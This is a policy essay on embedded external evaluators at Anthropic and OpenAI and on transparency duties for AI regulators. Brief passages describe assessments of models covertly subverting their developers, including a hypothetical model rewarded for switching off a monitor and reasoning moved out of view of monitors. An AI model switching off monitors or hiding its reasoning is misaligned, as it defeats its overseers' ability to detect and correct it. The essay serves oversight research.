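In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR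 team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the hardware, because engineers can point evaluators to things they would not have thought to search for.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can't veto a finding, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which largely match the material that is off limits. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information.

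Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
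- In the highest tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Readers therefore need to know the tier as well as the evaluator's name. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish even a favourable review. If it publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it found a problem, ran out of time or failed to get permission. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

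### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI offers the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

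| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the quality of its monitoring | Intermediate versions, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
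| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI uses after the main training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's position at OpenAI differs considerably from its position at Anthropic. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access the two have agreed on. In its alignment assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In November, the two still had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.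 METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions.

If METR finds nothing alarming, it will be able to say so about one very large run, but it won't have grounds to say the same about OpenAI's other runs or the company as a whole.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Helping a developer find faults during training may well make its models safer. But Goodfire will help improve the runs it reports on, so its reports will be weaker evidence than those of an evaluator who took no part in the training.

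### Apollo's terms in detail

Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to roughly 500 working days, compared with the 18 available on site to the Hugging Face investigators. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
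3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo can check the claim about training by looking at training code and data, and at records of what a model did, how it reasoned and what reward it received. It might find, for example, that a model received the maximum reward after switching off a monitor that had slowed it down. Apollo could then query intermediate versions from before and after that point to see whether the behaviour became more common. Someone who tested only the finished model might observe the behaviour but would struggle to find its cause.

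OpenAI controls the scope of Apollo's assessment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

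Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Both will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

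Apollo can't publish a claim on an OpenAI employee's word alone. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement confirming it) or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

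This rule is defensible because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company will find it much harder to disown a formal statement than an engineer's casual remark. The right to report refusals also gives OpenAI a reason to attest, since a report full of refusals would look bad. But when Apollo requests an attestation, it reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and if only three engineers worked on the monitor, their manager may guess who talked. Engineers who foresee this may say less. And when OpenAI refuses, readers might learn that Apollo could not confirm something about monitoring, but not whether the monitor had been off for a minute or a month.

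If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report that her manager is hiding a problem would probably go elsewhere or keep quiet.

### What the evaluators had asked for

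Nearly seven weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. As a minimal starting point, Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

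The OpenAI pilot largely adopts this design. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, had set out almost the same four claims, which developers must be able to make confidently before they continue. The last claim has since changed in a way that could matter. In October it was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the November version only requires it to be detectable, which could be true of a model whose written reasoning is clear but which nobody monitors. OpenAI's description of the pilot also includes the question of whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, so Apollo may test the stronger claim, and its reports should make clear which one it tested.

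In September, Apollo called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. It accepted less access for the pilot, which it described as an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. The weight of its findings will depend partly on timing. Unless OpenAI chooses to wait for a report, it may finish and release the model first, and the report could then influence only later decisions.

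On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's right to describe redactions and refusals meets much of the request for openness. But interviews are hardly private if OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo can publish what the staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

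A group of evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This standard would count against Accenture, which Anthropic has named as an evaluator and which is also Anthropic's business partner.

### Who controls publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. A source later told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, which fits the terms it announced that week.

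The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. An embedded evaluator might learn which training method saved a developer a year of work, and could use that knowledge in her next job without copying any files. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such an observer would discourage other employees from speaking frankly. A ban on simultaneous work would be less harmful if it covered only individual evaluators, not their organisations, because METR now has agreements with both companies and few organisations could replace it.

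Publication can also help people misuse a model, for example by explaining exactly which requests get past a filter. Apollo Research recognises that some of its research could be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. It believes that they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only some METR staff may see.

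These are good reasons for some redactions, but not for letting the developer make the final decision, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer redesigns a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text. Competitors would like to know this, and so would anyone relying on monitors that read the model's reasoning to catch deception. Under the Anthropic agreement, details of model architecture are off limits and open to redaction, so METR might have to say that a safeguard had weakened without being able to explain why.

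Evaluators may also soften their reports without any demand from the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of an earlier pilot with several developers. In it, METR disclosed that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions, but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn. METR was unusually candid about this choice, but readers need such comparisons to judge which developer is most careless.

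METR's terms at Anthropic handle the conflict best of the arrangements announced so far. The categories for redaction are narrow, and Anthropic has to expect a public objection if it stretches them. Outsiders still can't tell which side is right, because neither can show them the missing text, so somebody else would have to read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries or redacted versions of audit reports while their boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full text. A regulator with the full text could at least judge whether a passage belonged in the category the company claimed for it.

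### Did OpenAI keep its September pledge?

Many AI safety researchers say that OpenAI has not given evaluators the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He was one of three fired safety employees who questioned the company's commitment to embedded evaluation.

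OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

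The reply is a fair defence of the pilot's usefulness but a much weaker answer to the charge about the pledge. Six people with training records, intermediate models and four months can learn a lot, and no law forced OpenAI to admit them. But a lack of industry standards doesn't prevent a company from letting evaluators choose which employees to talk to, and Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which include a promise of independent assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but points out that OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's pledge.

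### What a report has to state

Evaluators could write "we found no evidence of sabotage" after a year of unrestricted searching or after a few hours of chatting with the model. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim that a test was designed to examine. Reports should include that claim, who chose it, the model version, and the software around the model. Who chose the claim matters because a developer that decides what to test can leave out a test it would fail.

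Evaluators should also describe their evidence. In its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR divided the non-public evidence into existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this evidence. Readers can then give less weight to a conclusion that rests only on an interview with a manager. For the same reason, evaluators should say when AI agents read the material, how much of it people checked, and how often the agents were wrong in that part.

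Refused access can change the meaning of a result. If an evaluator asked for 12 months of monitoring records and received three, a finding of "no attempts at subversion" covers only those three months. The evaluator's report should list the important requests that the developer refused and the reasons it gave. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the evaluator looked for something and didn't find it or never had the chance to look.

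A report can omit most of its evidence without any redactions, so counting redactions does not show how much is missing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the section contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked METR to comment. But the section relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, including Anthropic's own tests and a survey of its staff. METR stated that it had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Evaluators should state what kind of material is missing, which conclusions depend on it, and whether they agree that it should be secret.

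The report should also record disagreements between the evaluator and the developer. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. If a developer persuades an evaluator that apparent sabotage was a software fault, the report should describe the original finding and the explanation that changed it. If they still disagree, it should give both accounts. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator corrected a mistake or was persuaded to drop a valid finding.

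Common formats would make reports easier to compare. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers, partly so that readers can interpret their results consistently. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to state the conditions under which its findings hold. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. For example, if Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitor works and OpenAI replaces the monitor a month later, the finding should lapse until somebody tests the new one.

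## What a public regulator must explain and may keep secret

METR and Apollo explain their findings on terms they negotiated with developers. A public regulator has less choice, because the law usually requires officials to give reasons when they use coercive power. The law also forbids officials to reveal some of their evidence, so a regulator may have to justify refusing to approve a model without revealing the decisive test.

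### The duty to give reasons

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it at the time. The US Supreme Court set out this principle in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp* (1943), where it held that an agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It believed that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required it to refuse. The Court thought the commission had misread those decisions and sent the case back, although other grounds might have supported the same result.

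The commission then refused the managers again, this time relying on the statute and its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The rule got the managers a better explanation but no shares, though it does stop an agency's lawyers from inventing a justification in court that no official had considered. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that this is unusual, since courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeal court can affirm a lower court's judgment even if the reasons given for it were wrong. Agencies may be different because Congress gave the power to particular officials, who ought to exercise the judgment themselves.

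Under this rule, a regulator that refused a model because of a faulty cyberattack test could not defend the refusal in court by pointing to the developer's poor building security. The regulator could issue a second refusal on that ground. The *Chenery* dispute lasted about six years from the commission's first decision. Few frontier models stay commercially valuable for that long, so a model could lose most of its value before its developer won the case.

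A regulator's reasons must also follow from the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the federal road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had learned that most manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that passengers could detach, and it thought these would do little to increase belt use. The Court found this explanation inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, or explained why it could not require belts that passengers were unable to detach. The agency had also ignored the effect of inertia, since a manual belt has to be fastened before it works but an automatic belt works until somebody detaches it.

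An agency therefore has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". This test is fairly lenient. In an earlier case about trucking routes, the US Supreme Court stressed that judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. Judges can also disagree about whether an explanation passes. Four of the nine justices thought the agency had said enough about seatbelts, though they called its explanation "by no means a model".

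Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights establishes a right to good administration, which includes the right to be given reasons, to reply before an adverse decision, and to see one's own file, subject to confidentiality. The EU's courts check whether the affected person can understand the decision and whether a judge can review it. They can annul a decision for inadequate reasons alone, and an institution generally cannot supply missing reasons for the first time in court. The Commission would have to meet these requirements if it ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

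The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a written application. In ordinary informal cases, it does not require the agency to explain an approval, so it protects rejected applicants better than the public. For frontier AI, a wrongful approval could do far more harm than a wrongful refusal, so a licensing law should require reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

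### What a refusal would have to contain

"This model poses an unacceptable risk to national security" would not be an adequate statement of reasons for a refusal, because nobody could tell from it what the officials had found or how that led them to refuse. What counts as adequate depends on the legal test. For example, a law might forbid the release of a model if its safeguards fail on more than 2 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack.

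The regulator would first identify the version of the model and its filters. It would then report that evaluators made 200 requests, scored the results under a published rule, and found that 14 got past the filters. That is 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 11 percent, so the whole interval is above the limit. The regulator should also explain that this matters outside the laboratory because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 52 percent.

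The regulator would next answer the developer's reply. If the developer had objected that the evaluators used an old filter, the regulator might report that it repeated the 14 successful requests with the new filter and 11 still worked. *State Farm* suggests that the regulator should also address obvious alternatives to a refusal, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers. It might reject that option because the developer had no reliable way to check who its customers were. If the regulator had recently approved a competitor's model with similar results, it would have to explain why it decided differently this time. Finally, it should name the official responsible and say what would change the decision, such as a failure rate clearly below 2 percent in a larger test.

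The regulator could publish almost all of this. It would have to withhold the successful requests, but an outsider could follow the argument without them.

A vague legal test makes the explanation harder to write and more important. An official who halted a model under the July FRONTIER Act would have to explain what "imminent" meant in that case, and later officials would have to follow that interpretation or justify a different one. Over time, published reasons can make a standard much more predictable.

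### Five kinds of transparency

Even good explanations of individual decisions don't show outsiders whether a regulator has sensible aims or learns from its mistakes. In 2002 the economist Petra Geraats divided central-bank transparency into five kinds. Libich (2006) describes these in plain words as openness about the bank's aims, what it knows, how it works internally, how it explains its decisions, and how it evaluates them. The table applies Geraats's list to an AI regulator.

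| Kind | What a central bank discloses | What an AI regulator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Its aims, such as a 2 percent inflation target | A statement of the risk it may accept, how it weighs risk against delay, and any instructions from ministers |
| Economic | Its data, forecasts and models | A twice-yearly risk assessment with test results, incident counts and assumptions |
| Procedural | How it reaches decisions | A decision manual, and minutes showing how each member voted |
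| Policy | Each decision, the reasons and likely next steps | A reasoned notice of every approval, refusal and condition, with guidance on future cases |
| Operational | How well its past actions worked | An annual review comparing its predictions with what happened |

Eijffinger and Geraats (2003), in *How Transparent Are Central Banks?*, turned the five kinds of transparency into an index and scored nine central banks on what they disclosed. Researchers could score AI regulators the same way. The Trump administration's framework for reviewing frontier models would score poorly on procedures, since officials declined to publish it. But such an index mostly counts disclosures, so a regulator could score well by publishing inaccurate or evasive documents.

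The list is most useful for testing claims of secrecy. A regulator that cites security as a reason to withhold all five kinds is overclaiming, because the case for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds than for others. Publishing a regulator's voting rules or statement of aims doesn't help anyone attack a computer network. Economic transparency is the most dangerous kind, since detailed test results can reveal a weakness that attackers could use. Operational transparency mainly puts the officials at risk, by exposing their mistakes. If they approved a model on the assumption that the developer's staff would notice repeated misuse within a day, the annual review would have to report how long the staff really took.

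### How publication changes deliberation

Minutes and votes reveal less than a full transcript, and officials often argue that they cannot speak freely if outsiders will read every word. The US Federal Reserve provided an unusual opportunity to test that claim. It had long recorded the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, to help staff write the minutes. Most members did not know that staff had kept the transcripts. In late 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after five years.

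Researchers therefore have a full record of what members said both when they thought their words were private and when they knew the public would read them. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the words in these transcripts into topics and measure what each member talked about. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 could mislead, because the economy changed too. They therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newer members have more reason to impress outsiders:

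effect = (change among newer members) − (change among experienced members)

For example, if newer members cited five more figures per meeting after 1993 and experienced members cited two more, the estimated effect of transparency would be three more figures per meeting.

Hansen and colleagues found evidence for two opposing effects. Newer members seemed to prepare more, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the economy. But when the committee turned to the interest rate, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the chairman's subjects. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how far other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. The measure can't show whether the committee set better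 interest rates.

It also leaves out anything said outside the room. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. The committee consists of governors, who work in Washington, and presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. His figures imply that governors dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993, or about 5.5 times a year, but only four times in the next 20 years. Dissents by the regional presidents, who were subject to the same publication rule, fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publication alone therefore can't explain the change, but it may have affected governors more because they could easily negotiate in private.

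These effects could be worse at an AI regulator. A central banker who wants a good reputation has to impress economists and investors with many different interests. An AI official may hope for a job at one of about five developers, and a published transcript would show those developers who had argued against them. But publication would also expose an official who always took the developers' side.

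A long delay in publishing transcripts would protect discussion but seriously weaken accountability. Hansen, McMahon and Prat report in *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate* that in 2014 the European Central Bank intended to release its minutes only after 30 years. Even the Federal Reserve's five-year delay would keep a discussion of a model approved in 2026 secret until 2031, when developers would probably have replaced that model many times. An AI regulator could reasonably publish its reasons, votes and dissents immediately and its transcripts after two or three years. It should also record important meetings between members outside the formal sessions, or members will move their real arguments there.

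### What may stay secret, and for how long

The usual reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets, security and tests, and they stop applying at different times. A training method is no longer worth keeping secret once competitors discover it. A software flaw becomes less dangerous as people fix it, and a test question needs no protection after the regulator retires it. Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious may never be safe to publish. A regulator should give each redaction its own review date, because a single date for the whole file would come too early for some passages and too late for others.

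American officials have strong personal reasons to withhold too much. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and they face no comparable penalty for excessive secrecy. In 2019 the Supreme Court also made it easier for agencies to withhold business information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. A company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Agencies can generally withhold information that the company keeps private and gave to the government on the understanding that officials would keep it private too.

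The exemption for business information covers what an agency obtains from others, but generally not what its own staff produce. Results from government testers could therefore be easier to release than the same results from a developer or a private assessor, unless they reveal the developer's secrets. This is a modest argument for government testing, and people debating the use of private assessors have mostly overlooked it.

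Courts have ways to check secret material without publishing it. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required agencies that withhold documents to list what they are withholding and justify each item. An AI regulator could keep a similar public log. For example, an entry could show that six lines described as successful attack requests were removed from page 12, which official approved the redaction, and that it will be reviewed in March 2028. METR's and Apollo's contracts let them object publicly to a redaction, but a judge could order the regulator to restore the text.

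The 2013 *Kadi* judgment of the EU's highest court concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism. The court held that judges could examine confidential evidence themselves and decide whether the secrecy was justified. If it was, the authority might still be able to give the person a summary of the evidence, and the judges could consider whether the secrecy made it less convincing. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could rely on secret tests to refuse a licence, but the tests might count for less if the developer had no real chance to answer them.

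A reviewer with a security clearance could check the public summary against the full file. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. But once these lawyers have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain an incriminating fact. This would be less of a problem for a reviewer representing the public, because the summary's accuracy depends on the file. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer, so the regulator should not choose her.

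### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA, the American drug regulator, recently tried to publish its complete response letters, which it had long kept confidential. It sends one to a company when it will not approve a drug in its current form. Each letter describes specific deficiencies in the application and may recommend ways to fix them, according to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. Companies used to choose what to tell the public about these letters. Josh Morrison, in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, cites FDA researchers who compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, or about 14 percent.

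In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters issued from 2020 to 2024. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly. Analysts reported in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies now had less room to give explanations that differed from the agency's. Redactions and secret meeting minutes still left gaps.

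In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, objecting to how the agency had published letters about unapproved applications (Dickos and Butler 2026, *CRL Release Update*). The firm claimed that at least 36 of the 127 published letters concerned applications that nobody had publicly disclosed. FDA regulations treat the existence of such an application as confidential. The firm also accused the agency of leaving competitively sensitive details unredacted in four letters and of changing its longstanding policy without an adequate explanation. The last complaint implies that a regulator's duty to give reasons also covers its decisions about what to disclose.

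A drug company that petitioned the FDA over its release of rejection letters wanted notice before publication, ten days to object, and a written explanation if the agency overruled the objection, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. FDA officials had considered such a procedure under an earlier administration but decided they lacked the staff. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) that the agency later solved the staffing problem by not giving companies the chance to respond.

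The FDA stopped releasing drug rejection letters after the petition but did not confirm the pause until July. Days later it posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left by then. As of July, the agency had not explained the pause or the resumption. Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters, and the FDA has proposed a rule to strengthen its legal position. By November the disclosures appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

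A policy that depends on one official's enthusiasm can end when that official leaves, so Congress should write the duty to publish, and a procedure for redactions, into the law that creates an AI regulator. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a workable procedure. Companies would identify by page and line what they wanted to remove and justify each request, but the agency would make the final decision, as the European Medicines Agency already does. The proposal also includes a publication deadline, and a short neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable.

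Staffing should be a smaller obstacle for frontier AI, since the regulator might make only about 30 decisions a year. But with so few developers, removing a company's name would hardly disguise it, and competitors could learn a lot from an account of what went wrong, so the regulator could delay publishing some technical details. It should still announce a refusal without delay, because the refused model exists and the developer's staff may be using it. Approvals need even more attention than refusals. Since 2007 Congress has required the FDA to publish its main review documents when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, and an AI law could require the same for every approved model.

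### When an AI system did the analysis

AI systems could soon do much of the work that goes into these documents. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). An AI regulator has particular reason to use such systems, because a single evaluation can produce more text than the regulator's staff could read.

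In both *Chenery* and *State Farm*, the Supreme Court assumed that officials had reasons and wrote them down. An AI system can write a persuasive explanation for either result, and the explanation might not describe how the system reached its conclusion. An official might sign it after reading only part of it. A court would probably never find out, because judges have long been reluctant to question officials about how they made up their minds.

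Officials could also rerun an AI reviewer until it gives the answer they want. If the reviewer finds a model safe in 60 percent of runs, five runs have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one favourable report. The regulator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result, along with the instructions it gave the system. It should also disclose who made the reviewer, because the public has reason to object if the developer under examination made it, and the developer has reason to object if a competitor did.

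Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use, recording its purpose, versions, test results and monitoring. If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. At a licensing body, a new version of an AI reviewer could be stricter than the old one, raising the standard applicants must meet without any official deciding to do so. The regulator could detect this by running the new version on old cases before using it on new ones.

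He would also have courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems, a large change from asking whether the agency explained its decision. An audit might show that a system is right 97 percent of the time, but a developer challenging a refusal wants to know whether the system got its own case wrong. A better minimum for a refusal would be that a person has checked every fact the decision depends on. In the cyberattack example, an official could read the 14 successful requests in an afternoon. An approval depends on the AI reviewer not having missed anything, so staff would have to check a random sample of what it dismissed and publish the error rate.

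Caputo suggests that courts, legislators and the public could also use AI to find the assumptions that a long technical record depends on. A recent change to one American air-quality limit already took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. If AI makes explanations almost effortless to write, agencies may produce thousands of pages for every decision and make the important assumptions even harder to find. A law could limit this by requiring a signed statement of a few pages, written for readers without technical training, with the longer analysis attached as evidence.

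## Who can overrule, question or dismiss the regulator

Readers of a regulator's statement of reasons need some way to act on it, however clear it is. A court can cancel the decision, a committee can question the official who signed it, and in the United States the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies. Each notices different failures, and some failures are likely to escape all three.

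### What judges decide for themselves

American judges treat legal questions and technical questions differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a federal rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute let the government require observers but did not specify who would pay in that fishery. Under a 1984 precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court overruled that precedent and told judges to find the best reading themselves. A developer could bring a similar complaint if a regulator relied on a vague law to charge it for embedded evaluators.

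Courts defer far more to a regulator's technical judgments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had built a permanent store and the commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, reasoning that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so the prediction remains untested.

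Suppose officials use the July FRONTIER Act to halt a model that they expect to cause a catastrophe within a year. A judge would decide for herself whether "imminent" can mean within a year. If she thought it could, she would be reluctant to second-guess the forecast, provided the officials had explained it. Yet officials are more likely to get the forecast wrong than the meaning of the word.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can write a statute that leaves a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". If a law let the Commerce Secretary block any model that the Secretary reasonably considered too dangerous, judges would mostly check whether the Secretary had stayed within the outer limits of that power and had reasoned soundly.

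### European fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines that the Commission imposes on AI developers. This "unlimited jurisdiction" is unusually strong, but it covers only fines. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

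For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the 3 percent cap comes to €1.2 billion. If the Commission fined it €600 million, judges could themselves lower the fine to €400 million if they thought the violation less serious, or raise it as far as the cap if they thought it worse. In 2022 the EU's General Court used the same kind of power in a competition case, reducing Google's fine over its Android software from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

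Judges can annul an order to withdraw a model but cannot rewrite it, and they generally give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical assessments. They can increase a fine, but only if somebody challenges it. Normally only the developer has a reason to do that, so a fine that is far too low will probably never reach a court.

### Who can bring a case

Licensing creates a larger version of the same imbalance. A developer refused a license has lost money, and that loss gives it standing (the right to sue) in federal court. Someone who fears an approved model must show that the approval causes her a concrete, personal injury that is present or imminent and that the court could remedy.

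In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the drug agency's decision to relax its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The US Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case because the doctors neither prescribed nor took the drug. It rejected the argument that they should be allowed to sue because otherwise nobody might be able to.

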